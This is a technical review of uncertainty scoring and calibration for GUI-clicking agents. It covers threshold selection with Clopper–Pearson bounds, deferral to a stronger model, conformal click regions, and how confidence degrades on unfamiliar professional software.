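U = 0.6 × (1 − Σ pᵢ²) + 0.2 × H(p) / log M + 0.2 × [1 − (S₁ − S₂) / S₁]

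Suppose six clicks land in one patch, three in another and one in a third, all far apart. The third patch drops out, and the remaining regions have shares of 2/3 and 1/3:

U = 0.6 × 0.44 + 0.2 × 0.92 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.55

If all ten clicks land in one patch, separate rules for a single region give an uncertainty of 0.02.

The formula does not include the distance between regions. If ten clicks land in ten separate patches of one wide search field, the uncertainty is 0.94, although every click would hit the target. The score also describes the ten clicks as a group, but the agent carries out only one of them, chosen at random. In the example, the agent would carry out the stray click one time in ten, with the same uncertainty of 0.55 as any other click.

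Across six grounding models on ScreenSpot-Pro, the score's AUROC ranged from 0.634 to 0.816. On the four models for which average token probability was available, the score's AUROC was 0.018 to 0.054 higher. Average token probability is a weak baseline, and Li and colleagues later got better rankings from the coordinate digits alone.

The method's performance depends heavily on the sampling temperature. For Holo1.5-3B, AUROC was 0.68 at a temperature of 0.3 and 0.81 at 1.0. The method may therefore be much less useful with commercial models that don't let users set the temperature.

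### Choosing a threshold with the Clopper–Pearson bound

Suppose a threshold accepts n calibration clicks, and X of them miss. The true error rate could be higher than X/n, because the calibration set may have been a lucky draw. The one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound U allows for this. It is the error rate at which X or fewer misses would happen with a probability of only δ:

Σₖ C(n, k) × Uᵏ × (1 − U)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = δ, with k running from 0 to X

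C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k clicks out of n. *SafeGround* sets δ to 0.05, which gives a 95% bound.

With 10 misses in 100 accepted clicks, the bound is about 0.16. If the operator's limit is 0.15, the software has to reject this threshold, even though the observed error rate is 0.10. Eight misses would pass, with a bound of 0.14, and nine would just fail. A larger calibration set lowers the bound at the same error rate, so 100 misses in 1,000 accepted clicks give a bound of 0.117.

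With no misses, the bound simplifies to 1 − δ^(1/n). Even then, a limit of 10% requires at least 29 accepted clicks, and a limit of 1% requires at least 299.

The software sorts the calibration clicks by uncertainty and tries each value as a threshold. It keeps the loosest threshold whose bound is no higher than the operator's limit, because that lets the agent carry out the most clicks. If no threshold qualifies, it reports that the limit is unattainable.

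### Why the search needs a correction

The proof in *SafeGround* covers one threshold fixed in advance, but the algorithm tries every threshold at the full δ of 0.05. Each additional test is another chance for a bad threshold to pass by luck. If ten thresholds all break the limit and each independently has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%.

*SafeGround* cites *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021), a general framework for this kind of search that does include a correction. It treats each threshold as a separate statistical test and requires a procedure that limits the chance of even one false pass. The simplest is the Bonferroni correction, which divides δ by the number of thresholds. Another option is to examine fewer thresholds. The search in *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a paper on identifying molecules, repeatedly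 halves the range of candidate thresholds and divides δ by the number of steps.

A fifth of ScreenSpot-Pro is 316 clicks, which gives up to 316 thresholds or nine halving steps. These are the bounds for 10 misses in 100 accepted clicks:

| Search | δ for each threshold | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold fixed in advance | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Halving search, 9 thresholds | 0.0056 | 0.20 |
| Bonferroni, 316 thresholds | 0.00016 | 0.25 |

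Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe a search that tests each threshold at the full δ. It follows an order chosen beforehand, usually from strict to loose, and stops at the first threshold that fails. A very strict first threshold accepts too few clicks to pass. In *Certified by Abstention*, a study of text reasoning, Balaji (2026) gives an example in which the first threshold accepts nine answers and δ is 0.10, so the search fails at once for any error limit below 23%. He instead starts at a threshold loose enough to pass, which he chooses before looking at the calibration answers.

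Stopping at the first failure also works badly when the most confident clicks aren't the most accurate. Using PACE scores for UI-TARS-7B-SFT on ScreenSpot-Pro, Li and colleagues found an accuracy of 46.0% among the most confident 5% of clicks and 56.2% among the most confident 10%, although the smaller group contains only a few dozen clicks.

So the 95% guarantee in *SafeGround* does not follow from its proof. This probably matters little in practice, because neighbouring thresholds accept almost the same clicks, which makes their tests far from independent. A threshold that is much too loose will also have many more misses, so it is unlikely to pass. The true error rate will probably exceed the limit somewhat more often than 5% of the time, usually by a small margin. *Symmetry-Aware Likelihood-Orbit Aggregation for Selective Left-Right Claim Verification* (2026) uses the same kind of uncorrected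 search on a different problem but explicitly claims no such guarantee.

Balaji points out that even with a correction, a 95% guarantee counts every refusal as a success, because a system that carries out no clicks makes no errors. If a limit is so strict that the software finds a threshold for only one calibration set in ten, half of those thresholds could be wrong without breaking the guarantee. In his simulations, a corrected search produced a bad threshold in at most 0.3% of all calibration sets, but in one setting 69% of the thresholds it produced were bad. Most of the bad thresholds exceeded the limit only slightly. An operator who keeps collecting new calibration sets until one passes therefore can't rely on the result.

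### Error control and retained clicks

*SafeGround* randomly split ScreenSpot-Pro into calibration and test clicks 100 times. For every model, the average error among accepted test clicks stayed below the chosen limit. But an average can stay below the limit even if 20 of the 100 splits exceed it, so this is weaker evidence than it appears. Counting the splits that exceeded the limit would test this directly, but the paper reports only means and standard deviations.

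The spread score also kept more of the correct clicks than average token probability did at the same limits. At lower limits, such as 0.38, often no token-probability threshold met the limit. Few operators would consider even 0.38 strict, because it allows more than a third of accepted clicks to miss.

Kumar and colleagues tried a related method, conformal risk control, which aims to limit the expected error among accepted clicks. With a limit of 0.20, every score allowed a usable threshold on ScreenSpot-v2, but this is a weak test because the four open models miss only 4.5% to 12.2% of those targets and would meet the limit by accepting every click. On ScreenSpot-Pro, only the two probes and one score that combines token probability with repeated clicks allowed a usable threshold. Balaji objects that the method does not directly apply to this kind of error. It requires a quantity that changes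 in only one direction as the threshold loosens, and the error among accepted answers can rise and fall.

### Handing doubtful clicks to a stronger model

An agent can pass its doubtful clicks to another model instead of stopping. In *SafeGround*, small grounding models kept the clicks below the uncertainty threshold and handed the rest to Gemini 3 Pro, which had an accuracy of 53.28% on its own. These are the accuracies of the combined systems on ScreenSpot-Pro:

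| Small model | Alone | Limit 0.34 | Limit 0.42 | Limit 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holo1.5-7B | 52.41% | 58.66% | 55.73% | 52.41% |
| Holo1.5-3B | 45.45% | 53.44% | 52.02% | 47.35% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 41.58% | 53.68% | 53.04% | 47.91% |
| GUI-Actor-2.5VL-7B | 45.69% | 55.18% | 53.60% | 49.17% |
| GUI-Actor-2VL-7B | 40.79% | 55.18% | 53.99% | 50.67% |
| GTA1-7B | 46.88% | Unattainable | Unattainable | 49.96% |

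The best result, 58.66%, is 5.38 points above Gemini alone. The other models gain between 0.16 points (about two clicks) and 1.90 points at the same limit. Across the paper's five limits, only 11 of the 27 attainable combinations beat Gemini alone.

The combined system differs from Gemini alone only on the clicks that the small model keeps. The gain is therefore:

gain = share of clicks kept × (small model's accuracy on them − Gemini's accuracy on them)

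If Holo1.5-7B kept half the clicks, it must have been almost 11 points more accurate than Gemini on that half. The result depends on the stronger model being barely stronger than the small one. GPT-6 Astra now scores 92.7% on the same test set. In a system that used it as the stronger model, letting a small model keep clicks with an error rate near 34% would almost certainly lower accuracy. The small model could still save money, but the operator would need a much stricter error limit.

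### Why an average limit doesn't make each confidence accurate

A 10% error limit applies to the accepted clicks as a group, not to each kind of click separately. Suppose the agent carries out 80 clicks on large buttons, with an error rate of 2%, and 20 on small icons, with an error rate of 42%. The expected number of misses is 1.6 + 8.4 = 10 out of 100, so the group meets the limit even though nearly half the clicks on icons miss.

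The difference matters when mistakes have unequal costs. If asking a person costs 1 unit and a wrong click costs L units, it is worth asking whenever:

P(miss) × L > 1

If a wrong click in a menu is twice as bad as stopping to ask the user, the agent should ask when the chance of a miss is above 50%. If a wrong click on a payment is 100 times as bad as asking, it should ask when the chance is above 1%. To apply this rule, the agent needs an accurate probability for each click, or at least a separate limit for each kind of action, set with calibration clicks of that kind. Even then, the guarantee holds only for clicks that resemble the calibration set. Kumar and colleagues advise against automatically approving high-confidence clicks when the consequences are irreversible, as with financial transactions or deleting files.

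### What withholding clicks by PACE score achieves

An operator can also choose what share of clicks to withhold and accept the resulting error rate, which requires neither a probability nor a guaranteed error limit. For EvoCUA-8B on ScreenSpot-Pro, Li and colleagues report that withholding the 30% of clicks with the lowest PACE scores stops 56.1% of the wrong clicks.

Their figures imply that about 44 of every 100 clicks in this test were wrong, which gives the following breakdown per 100 clicks:

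| Clicks withheld | Wrong clicks stopped | Correct clicks withheld | Error rate among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 44% |
| 30 | 25 | 5 | 28% |
| 50 | 35 | 15 | 19% |

The first 30 withheld clicks are mostly wrong, but half of the next 20 are correct. With a perfect ranking, withholding 30 clicks would stop 30 of the 44 wrong ones, or 68%. After withholding half its clicks, this agent still misses on almost one in five of the rest.

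Coordinate entropy with equal weights does almost as well as PACE, stopping 55.9% of the wrong clicks at the same withholding rate. The difference is larger on ScreenSpot-v2, where withholding 30% of clicks stops 72.2% of the wrong ones with PACE and 59.5% with equal weights.

The weights also help more when the agent carries out only its most confident clicks. Averaged over five agents on ScreenSpot-Pro, accuracy among the most confident 5% of clicks was 73.2% with PACE and 63.8% with equal weights. Among the most confident 50%, it was 59.1% with PACE and 57.8% with equal weights.

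### Conformal click regions

Instead of deciding whether to trust a click, the software can draw a region around it that is likely to contain the target. Kumar and colleagues use a disk centred on the predicted click and count the disk as successful if it contains the centre of the target's box. The simplest version has the same radius everywhere. For each calibration click, they measure the distance R from the click to the centre of the target, and they choose the radius r that covers the desired share of these distances:

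r = 90th percentile of R₁, …, Rₙ

If new clicks resemble the calibration clicks, a new disk contains the target's centre about 90% of the time. An adaptive version uses an uncertainty score u to draw smaller disks for clicks that look safe:

r(new click) = u(new click) × 90th percentile of R₁/u₁, …, Rₙ/uₙ

The paper's abstract gives a reduction in radius of 40% to 60%, but its four worked examples fall short of that:

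| Model and test set | Fixed radius | Average adaptive radius | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| POINTS-GUI-G-8B, OSWorld-G | 743 pixels | 481 pixels | 35% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, ScreenSpot-Pro | 1,469 pixels | 1,076 pixels | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, OSWorld-G | 837 pixels | 620 pixels | 26% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, ScreenSpot-Pro | 1,124 pixels | 900 pixels | 20% |

On the open models, coverage for both versions was within one percentage point of the intended 90%. A third version, which estimates percentiles of the distance directly, produced disks that contained the target 93% to 95% of the time but were larger. Coverage for Gemini 3.1 Pro on ScreenSpot-Pro was slightly low, at 88.4% for an intended 90% and 92.6% for an intended 95%.

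Regions with accurate coverage can still be too large to be useful. A disk with a radius of 481 pixels has about 35% of the area of a 1,920 by 1,080 pixel screen, and may contain most of the program's controls. If the software held a click whenever a dangerous button lay inside its region, disks this large would make it hold many harmless clicks.

The regions are large because the agents often miss. If an agent misses 40% of its targets, a region that succeeds 90% of the time has to reach the targets of most of those misses, however far away they are. On ScreenSpot-v2, where the same models hit about nine targets in ten, fixed radii range from 132 to 269 pixels. More accurate agents should get smaller regions, but the radius won't shrink to zero because even a correct click on a wide button can be far from the button's centre.

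### Ranking misses by their size

A score that is good at detecting misses may be poor at telling small misses from large ones. Kumar and colleagues tested how well each score orders the wrong clicks by their relative distance d, on a compressed scale that keeps a few extreme misses from dominating:

severity = log(1 + d)

A near miss with d = 1.5 has a severity of 0.92, and a click on the other side of the screen with d = 50 has a severity of 3.93.

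On open models, the score that best detected misses was seldom also the best at this ranking. On commercial models, the same score was best at both in 9 of 12 combinations, probably because there were only eight scores to choose from.

On open models, scores based on hidden states were usually best at detecting misses, but were best at ranking severity in only 4 of the 16 combinations. In 11 of the other 12, the best score for severity used repeated clicks, for example by measuring how many landed near the main one. A hidden-state probe learns from labels that only distinguish hits from misses, so its training doesn't reward it for separating a miss of 10 pixels from one of 1,000. Repeated clicks carry some of that information, because a model whose predictions are split between two distant controls will click on both.

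An operator with access to hidden states could therefore use a probe to decide which clicks to withhold, then use the scatter of repeated clicks to decide which of those a person should see first.

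## What happens to calibration on unfamiliar applications

Software can be unfamiliar because the agent saw little of it in training or because the operator has no labelled clicks from it. Either can make a confidence score misleading. The confidence measurements below cover single clicks. Tests that hold out whole applications also cover other actions, but they report only accuracy.

### Confidence stays high when accuracy falls

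Li and colleagues compared the mean token probability of two open agents with their accuracy on consumer screens (ScreenSpot-v2) and professional ones (ScreenSpot-Pro):

| Agent | Test set | Accuracy | Mean token probability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-UI-8B | Consumer | 0.945 | 0.952 | 0.007 |
| MAI-UI-8B | Professional | 0.494 | 0.939 | 0.445 |
| EvoCUA-8B | Consumer | 0.910 | 0.875 | −0.035 |
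| EvoCUA-8B | Professional | 0.352 | 0.833 | 0.481 |

On professional software, MAI-UI-8B's accuracy fell by 45 percentage points and its confidence fell by 1. EvoCUA-8B's accuracy fell by 56 points and its confidence by 4. Expected calibration error (ECE) can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and average accuracy, so on this software it is at least 0.445 for MAI-UI-8B and 0.481 for EvoCUA-8B.

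The close match on consumer screens is probably a coincidence, because nothing ties the average probability of digits, brackets and commas to the share of clicks that hit their targets. An operator who checked this score only on consumer software would still conclude that it was well calibrated.

The average hardly moves because right and wrong clicks have similar scores. EvoCUA-8B's two averages are what one would see if its right clicks averaged 0.88 and its wrong clicks 0.81 on both test sets:

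consumer: 0.910 × 0.88 + 0.090 × 0.81 ≈ 0.875

professional: 0.352 × 0.88 + 0.648 × 0.81 ≈ 0.83

On these figures, the average would stay above 0.80 even if every click missed.

Training an agent to state its confidence reduces miscalibration but doesn't eliminate it. The HyperClick model of Zhang and colleagues still had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.249 on ScreenSpot-Pro.

### Ranking can improve while calibration gets worse

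AUROC measures how often correct clicks get higher confidence than wrong clicks from the same test set. If confidence stays about the same on screens from professional applications, AUROC can stay the same too, regardless of how many clicks are wrong. Calibration compares confidence with the hit rate, so it fails when the hit rate drops but confidence doesn't.

In the data of Kumar and colleagues, ranking was in fact better on professional software. These are the AUROCs on ScreenSpot-v2 and then ScreenSpot-Pro for sequence probability and for SAPLMA, the small neural network that reads hidden states:

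| Model | Accuracy | Sequence probability | SAPLMA probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 88.3% → 27.4% | 0.724 → 0.873 | 0.817 → 0.883 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 92.7% → 44.7% | 0.664 → 0.804 | 0.764 → 0.889 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 87.8% → 40.7% | 0.714 → 0.780 | 0.762 → 0.877 |
| POINTS-GUI-G-8B | 95.5% → 58.3% | 0.693 → 0.766 | 0.843 → 0.881 |

The probe results are less surprising given that Kumar and colleagues fitted a new probe for each test set, and the probes fitted on professional screens had more wrong clicks to learn from. Fitting can't explain why sequence probability also improved, because that method doesn't use any. Coordinate entropy and PACE need no fitting either, and both ranked clicks better on ScreenSpot-Pro than on consumer screens for all eight agents that Li and colleagues tested. PACE's average AUROC was 0.75 on consumer screens and 0.84 on professional ones.

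The kinds of error probably differ between consumer and professional screens. On easy consumer screens, a larger share of the misses may come from faulty labels or clicks just outside the target, which no score detects well. On professional screens, agents often fail to locate the target even roughly, and their probability spreads over distant parts of the screen. A test set that mixes large buttons with tiny icons also produces a wide range of confidence, much of it due to real differences in difficulty.

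Confidence scores sometimes get worse at ranking correct actions above incorrect ones on unfamiliar applications. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the AUROC of self-consistency, which counts how many separate places five repeated clicks land in, fell from 0.730 to 0.505 when the model was tested on ScreenSpot-Pro. All six of the model's sampling scores had AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.51 on that benchmark, including two that Kumar and colleagues computed from the probabilities of the sampled text rather than from click positions. This pattern suggests a fault in the samples more than an effect of professional software. The same model's self-consistency had an AUROC of 0.771 on OSWorld-G.

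Where ranking does survive, an operator can still pick out good clicks. This table gives accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro among each agent's most confident clicks according to PACE:

| Agent | Top 5% | Top 10% | Top 20% | Top 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoCUA-8B | 97.7% | 97.7% | 93.2% | 81.0% |
| MAI-UI-8B | 90.0% | 88.0% | 88.5% | 82.8% |
| UGround-V1-7B | 91.9% | 82.1% | 71.5% | 46.7% |
| UI-TARS-7B-DPO | 40.5% | 55.4% | 63.5% | 49.8% |

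An agent can carry out only the top fifth of its clicks by confidence without any labels from the new software, but labels are needed to know whether those clicks are right 93% of the time or 64%.

### What a confidence of 0.90 becomes

Suppose an operator has calibrated EvoCUA-8B's confidence on consumer screens, so that clicks with a confidence of 0.90 are right 90% of the time. We can use Bayes' rule to calculate how often such clicks are right on professional screens if right clicks have the same distribution of scores on both kinds of screen, and wrong clicks do too.

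It is easiest to work with odds, the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. For a click with score s:

odds of being right, given s = a / (1 − a) × P(s | right) / P(s | wrong)

Here a is the agent's overall accuracy. The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, measures how much more common the score is among right clicks than among wrong ones. On consumer screens a is 0.910, so the overall odds are 10.1. A calibrated 0.90 means odds of 9, which gives the likelihood ratio:

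9 / 10.1 = 0.89

If the two distributions stay fixed, so does this ratio. On professional screens a is 0.352 and the overall odds are 0.543:

new odds = 0.543 × 0.89 = 0.483

new probability = 0.483 / 1.483 ≈ 0.33

Clicks with a confidence score of 0.90 were right 90% of the time on familiar applications, but only 33% of the time on professional screens. The agent hit 91% of its targets on familiar applications, so a score of 0.90 already marked a click as slightly worse than average. On professional screens, where the agent is less accurate overall, a slightly worse than average click is right about a third of the time.

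The same calculation works for any other value, because the fall in accuracy divides all the odds by about 18.6:

| Calibrated on consumer screens | On professional screens |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.84 |
| 0.95 | 0.51 |
| 0.90 | 0.33 |
| 0.80 | 0.18 |
| 0.50 | 0.05 |

To be 90% sure that an action on a professional screen is correct, the operator would have to require a confidence of about 0.994 on a scale calibrated with consumer applications. Few calibration sets contain enough clicks to distinguish 0.994 from 0.98. For MAI-UI-8B, the same calculation converts a confidence of 0.90 on the consumer scale to a 0.34 probability of being correct on professional screens.

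### Testing the assumption

Statisticians call this situation label shift, in which the proportion of right and wrong cases changes but each kind still looks the same. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the literature on label shift includes methods to correct for it. These methods work only if right cases and wrong cases each look the same as before.

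A change in AUROC means that the distributions of scores for right and wrong clicks have changed, because AUROC doesn't depend on how many clicks are right. For EvoCUA-8B, the AUROC of coordinate entropy was 0.738 on consumer screens and 0.847 on professional ones. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the AUROC of sequence probability rose from 0.724 to 0.873. Qwen made well over a hundred wrong clicks on the smaller set, so chance can't plausibly explain its increase, and the distributions must have changed.

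The scores of right and wrong clicks moved apart on professional screens, which changes the probability that a click with a given score is right. Suppose 8.9% of right clicks and 10% of wrong ones scored near 0.90 on consumer screens, giving the ratio of 0.89 above. If only 5% of wrong clicks score near 0.90 on professional screens, the ratio is 1.78 and the probability is 0.49 instead of 0.33. Clicks with high scores may therefore be right more often than the table predicts, and those with low scores less often.

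So 0.33 is an estimate of how much harm the fall in accuracy does by itself. Nobody has published a measurement of EvoCUA-8B's calibrated confidence on ScreenSpot-Pro. Even the more favourable 0.49 is far below 0.90, and a better ranking does not close that gap.

### Which scores remain the best ones

An operator moving to new software might also ask whether the best confidence score will still be the best one. Kumar and colleagues examined this by listing their scores in order of AUROC for each combination of model and test set, then measuring how similar the lists were. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. With n scores and a difference dᵢ between the two positions of score i:

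ρ = 1 − 6 × Σ dᵢ² / (n × (n² − 1))

If two lists of four scores differ only in that the middle two have swapped places, ρ is 0.8.

| What changes | Pairs of lists | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Test set, with the same open model | 24 | 0.79 |
| Open model, with the same test set | 24 | 0.69 |
| From an open model to a commercial one, with the same test set | 12 | 0.08 |

The open models' lists contain 27 scores, but the comparison with commercial models uses only the eight scores available for both and includes only one open model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B. The shorter list doesn't explain the low correlation with commercial models, because the correlation between open models on those eight scores is still 0.62. The 12 correlations with commercial models range from −0.76 to 0.88, and their average has a 95% interval from −0.22 to 0.37. The average is 0.39 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, −0.04 for GPT-5.4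 and −0.11 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. One of Gemini's correlations, −0.74, comes from the consumer-screen results, which malformed answers may have distorted.

These correlations compare rankings of methods, not calibration. If every method kept the same rank on consumer and professional screens, ρ would be 1, even if actions with a sequence probability of 0.90 were correct only 33% of the time on professional screens. Kumar and colleagues make the same distinction, but readers who see only "0.79 across test sets" could easily mistake it for evidence that confidence values carry over.

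Even as a guide to choosing a method, the correlation of 0.79 is slightly too optimistic. Some scores, such as the plain Mahalanobis distance, perform poorly nearly everywhere, and their consistently low rank raises the correlation but doesn't help in choosing among the good ones. For UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a different score comes first on each of the four test sets. Kumar and colleagues recommend reusing a shortlist of scores on new data only when the model stays the same, and rechecking the order with local labels when the model changes.

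Less is known about how the probes would perform on unfamiliar software, because each was tested only on the test set it was trained on. The high correlation therefore suggests that a probe retrained on the new software will probably still be among the best scores, but we can't infer from it how well the old probe would work there. Kumar and colleagues call training on one test set and testing on another a natural follow-up, and the data they released can be used to do this.

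Calibration will probably be worse on unfamiliar applications. A probe may have learned which programs in its training data are difficult, but this is useless or misleading in a new program. Damani and colleagues' linear probe was also much less well calibrated on new sets of text questions.

### Why an error limit needs similar software

An error limit is usually guaranteed only if the new clicks and the calibration clicks are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their joint distribution. Clicks from a new application generally break this condition.

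Suppose a threshold for EvoCUA-8B is set so that 95% of the clicks it accepts in consumer software are correct. If the score distributions stay fixed while accuracy falls as it did on ScreenSpot-Pro, the odds calculation gives only 51% correct among accepted clicks. More calibration clicks from consumer software would not help, because they would only make the estimate of the error rate on consumer software more precise.

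*SafeGround* doesn't test calibration on unfamiliar applications. Its calibration clicks, which average about 14 per program, come from the same 23 programs as its test clicks, so the experiment provides no evidence about the error rate on other programs.

The coverage guarantee for Gemini 3.1 Pro's click regions appears to fail on ScreenSpot-Pro, where coverage was 92.6%, 88.4% and 79.5% instead of the intended 95%, 90% and 80%. Kumar and colleagues suspect the cause is a mismatch between the calibration and test clicks, and they advise checking coverage on the specific software being used.

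A small calibration set could produce a similar shortfall without any mismatch. The paper's formula takes the plain 90th percentile of the calibration distances, without the small upward correction that the standard guarantee requires. If Gemini's results came from 300 instructions, as they did on ScreenSpot-v2, the fifth used for calibration would be 60 clicks. The plain percentile of 60 distances covers a new click about 89% of the time on average, or about 93.5% and 79% for the other two targets. Gemini's shortfall is therefore weak evidence of a mismatch. Both groups of clicks also came from the same test set, so the example is little help in predicting how far coverage would fall in a new application.

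Feng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, try to deal with shift directly. Their system for phone agents estimates the risk of each proposed action and withholds the risky ones. Its labels record whether an action is harmful, not whether a click hits its target. They calibrate the threshold with conformal risk control and give more weight to calibration actions from apps that are common in actual use:

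weight of an app = its share of actions in use / its share of calibration actions

If a banking app accounts for 10% of the calibration actions and 40% of the actions in use, each of its calibration actions counts four times. Feng and colleagues cap extreme weights and suggest extending the weighting to operating systems, devices, screen layouts and languages.

Such weights can correct for a change in how often familiar apps appear, but not for a new app, because it has no calibration actions to weight. A redesigned app has the same problem if the software treats the new version as a separate app. Treating both versions as one app avoids this problem, but requires assuming that the redesign didn't change what a risk score means.

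The guarantee is also weaker than Feng and colleagues describe. They write that a setting of 0.01 keeps harmful actions to 1% of those carried out automatically, but their formula averages over all proposed actions, including the withheld ones. If the system carries out half of the proposed actions, 2% of those it carries out could be harmful without exceeding the limit, even when the calibration data are a perfect match.

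### Unfamiliar software or smaller targets?

The fall from ScreenSpot-v2 to ScreenSpot-Pro has several causes. ScreenSpot-Pro uses less familiar professional programs, but it also has smaller targets, higher resolutions and harder instructions, so the confidence gap should not be attributed to unfamiliarity alone.

Zooming in removes about three quarters of GPT-5.4's misses on ScreenSpot-Pro, so for at least this model, most errors seem to come from small targets. Zooming doesn't make an application such as Photoshop more familiar to the model, so unfamiliarity can't account for most of the misses. Target size may not explain the whole improvement, though, because repeated looks also give the model extra chances to correct itself.

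Wang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Perturbed*, separate some of the causes by changing one thing at a time. They took 390 steps from recorded web tasks and rendered each page in four ways: unchanged, restyled with shuffled buttons, zoomed out to 70%, and with smaller text. They also wrote two instructions for each target, a direct one such as "click the Submit button" and a relational one such as "click the button above X". Three models built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave these results, with the direct figures worked out from the published averages:

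| Model | Direct instruction | Relational instruction | Loss from zoom, direct | Loss from zoom, relational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 87% | 45% | 3.3 points | 4.9 points |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 91% | 35% | 6.2 points | 5.4 points |
| GTA1-7B | 93% | 66% | 3.6 points | 7.9 points |

Rewording the instruction lowered UI-TARS-1.5-7B's accuracy by 56 points on the same web pages, as much as moving from consumer to professional software lowered EvoCUA-8B's. A large drop in accuracy, and presumably a large calibration error, can therefore occur in a familiar application if the user describes targets in an unusual way.

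The effect of zoom looks small by comparison, but the test was mild. Zooming out to 70% only halves a target's area, while the average ScreenSpot-Pro target takes up about 1/29 as much of the screen as the average target in the original ScreenSpot.

Restyling the pages is the closest the study comes to testing a new version of an interface. It changed average accuracy by less than three percentage points, and the change was statistically significant in only one of the 12 comparisons. Many individual outcomes still changed. With relational instructions, restyling switched 21.5% of GTA1-7B's clicks between right and wrong, in nearly equal numbers each way. A constant confidence equal to the average accuracy would have stayed calibrated, but a score meant to identify the wrong clicks would have had to change for about a fifth of all clicks.

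The study measured only accuracy, so it is unknown whether any score changes in that way. Running PACE or a probe on the same pairs of pages would show whether one does for web software. For ScreenSpot, comparing consumer and professional targets of similar size would at least remove the most obvious difference between them.

### Tests that hold out whole applications

Two older task datasets hold some applications out of the training data. One is AndroidControl, which contains recorded phone tasks. *On the Effects of Data Scale on UI Control Agents* (2024) describes its test groups. The other is *Mind2Web* (2023), which holds out some websites.

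| Test group | What the training data leave out | Size |
|---|---|---|
| AndroidControl, unseen apps | The apps | 631 tasks, 3,475 steps, 64 apps |
| AndroidControl, unseen categories | Every app of that kind | 700 tasks, 3,891 steps, 68 apps |
| Mind2Web, cross-website | The websites, but not others in their field | 177 tasks |
| Mind2Web, cross-domain | Two whole fields, information and services | 912 tasks, 73 websites |

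Nobody seems to have published calibration error or AUROC for any of these groups. The Critic Experience Bank of Zeng and colleagues comes closest, but it uses 1,009 Mind2Web tasks, the same number as in the training group, so its results probably don't cover the held-out websites.

There are accuracy figures, however. Wang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-JEPA*, trained a small phone agent on AndroidControl that scores a list of possible actions instead of writing one out. With an instruction for each step, it got 84.06% of 3,858 steps right on apps and tasks like those in training, and 78.64% of all 8,444 test steps. The remaining 4,586 steps involve new apps, new tasks or new categories, and their accuracy follows by subtraction:

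(8,444 × 78.64% − 3,858 × 84.06%) / 4,586 ≈ 74%

When the agent received only the overall goal, the figure fell from 61% to 48% by the same calculation. These steps include typing, scrolling and opening apps as well as taps. A step counts as right only if it matches the recorded one.

Falls of 10 and 13 points are much smaller than the 45 to 56 points between the two ScreenSpot sets. If the score distributions stayed fixed, actions with a previously calibrated confidence of 0.90 would be correct about 83% of the time in the first case and 84% in the second. A careful operator could allow for that error, though it would be noticeable. The comparison is rough because it rests on one small agent, mixes new apps with new tasks, and concerns phone apps, which tend to share menus and gestures. Still, it suggests that a new application does not necessarily ruin calibration if its targets are ordinary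 in size and its design follows familiar conventions.

GUI-JEPA's training already converts its scores into a probability for each listed action. Comparing those probabilities with the outcomes, separately for familiar and unseen apps, would give the first direct measurement of calibration on unseen apps.

ScreenSpot-Pro could also be used to test calibration on unfamiliar applications. Researchers could fit a probe and its probability curve on 22 programs, test them on the twenty-third, and repeat this for each program. With about 69 clicks per program, the individual results would be noisy, but the average over all 23 would show how much calibration worsens on unfamiliar programs. Researchers could also hold out each of the three operating systems in turn. No study appears to have done either, or to have tested confidence on successive versions of the same program.

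### Recalibrating with a few local labels

Li and colleagues advise operators to monitor each application separately and build a new calibration set when conditions change. How many clicks would someone have to label for each new set?

If only the overall accuracy has changed, the operator needs to estimate a single number. Correcting for it adds the same amount to every click's log-odds, which is logistic scaling with only the constant left to fit. Here is how well different numbers of local labels would pin down the new meaning of EvoCUA-8B's 0.90, assuming the true accuracy is 35.2%:

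| Labelled clicks | 95% range for accuracy | What 0.90 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.14 to 0.56 | 0.13 to 0.53 |
| 50 | 0.22 to 0.48 | 0.20 to 0.46 |
| 200 | 0.29 to 0.42 | 0.26 to 0.39 |

With twenty labels, an operator can discover that actions scored 0.90 are no longer correct 90% of the time, but would need far more to estimate the true probability precisely. Since the score distributions also shift in practice, the operator would need more labels to fit the slope as well.

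An operator without labels could in principle estimate accuracy on an unfamiliar application from the change in average confidence, but EvoCUA-8B's mean token probability differs too little between right and wrong clicks for this to work. If right clicks average 0.88 and wrong ones 0.81, a shift of 0.01 in either average changes the accuracy estimate by several percentage points, and the operator can't detect that shift without labels.

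No published study seems to have tested local recalibration on GUI clicks. The nearest evidence concerns whole tasks and comes from agents that answer questions, write code or work in simulated environments. Xuan and colleagues trained search agents to state their confidence, then tested them on familiar questions and on 1,000 questions from a collection they had not trained on. Training reduced calibration error by up to 68%, and the improvement carried over to the new questions. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026), which introduced the trajectory features known as HTC, trained one calibrator on several collections of tasks. That calibrator had the lowest calibration error on GAIA, a set of assistant tasks outside its training data. A calibrator trained on many applications might likewise be a better starting point for a new application than one trained on a single program.

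*Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) bases confidence on how similar past tasks turned out, without any training. On AppWorld, a simulated set of apps that agents operate through code, the method had an average AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.72 for stated confidence. The AUROC rose as the collection of past tasks grew. The paper calls this "better calibration", but AUROC measures only ranking. The method also gives its score after the task is finished, which is too late to stop a wrong click in an unfamiliar program.
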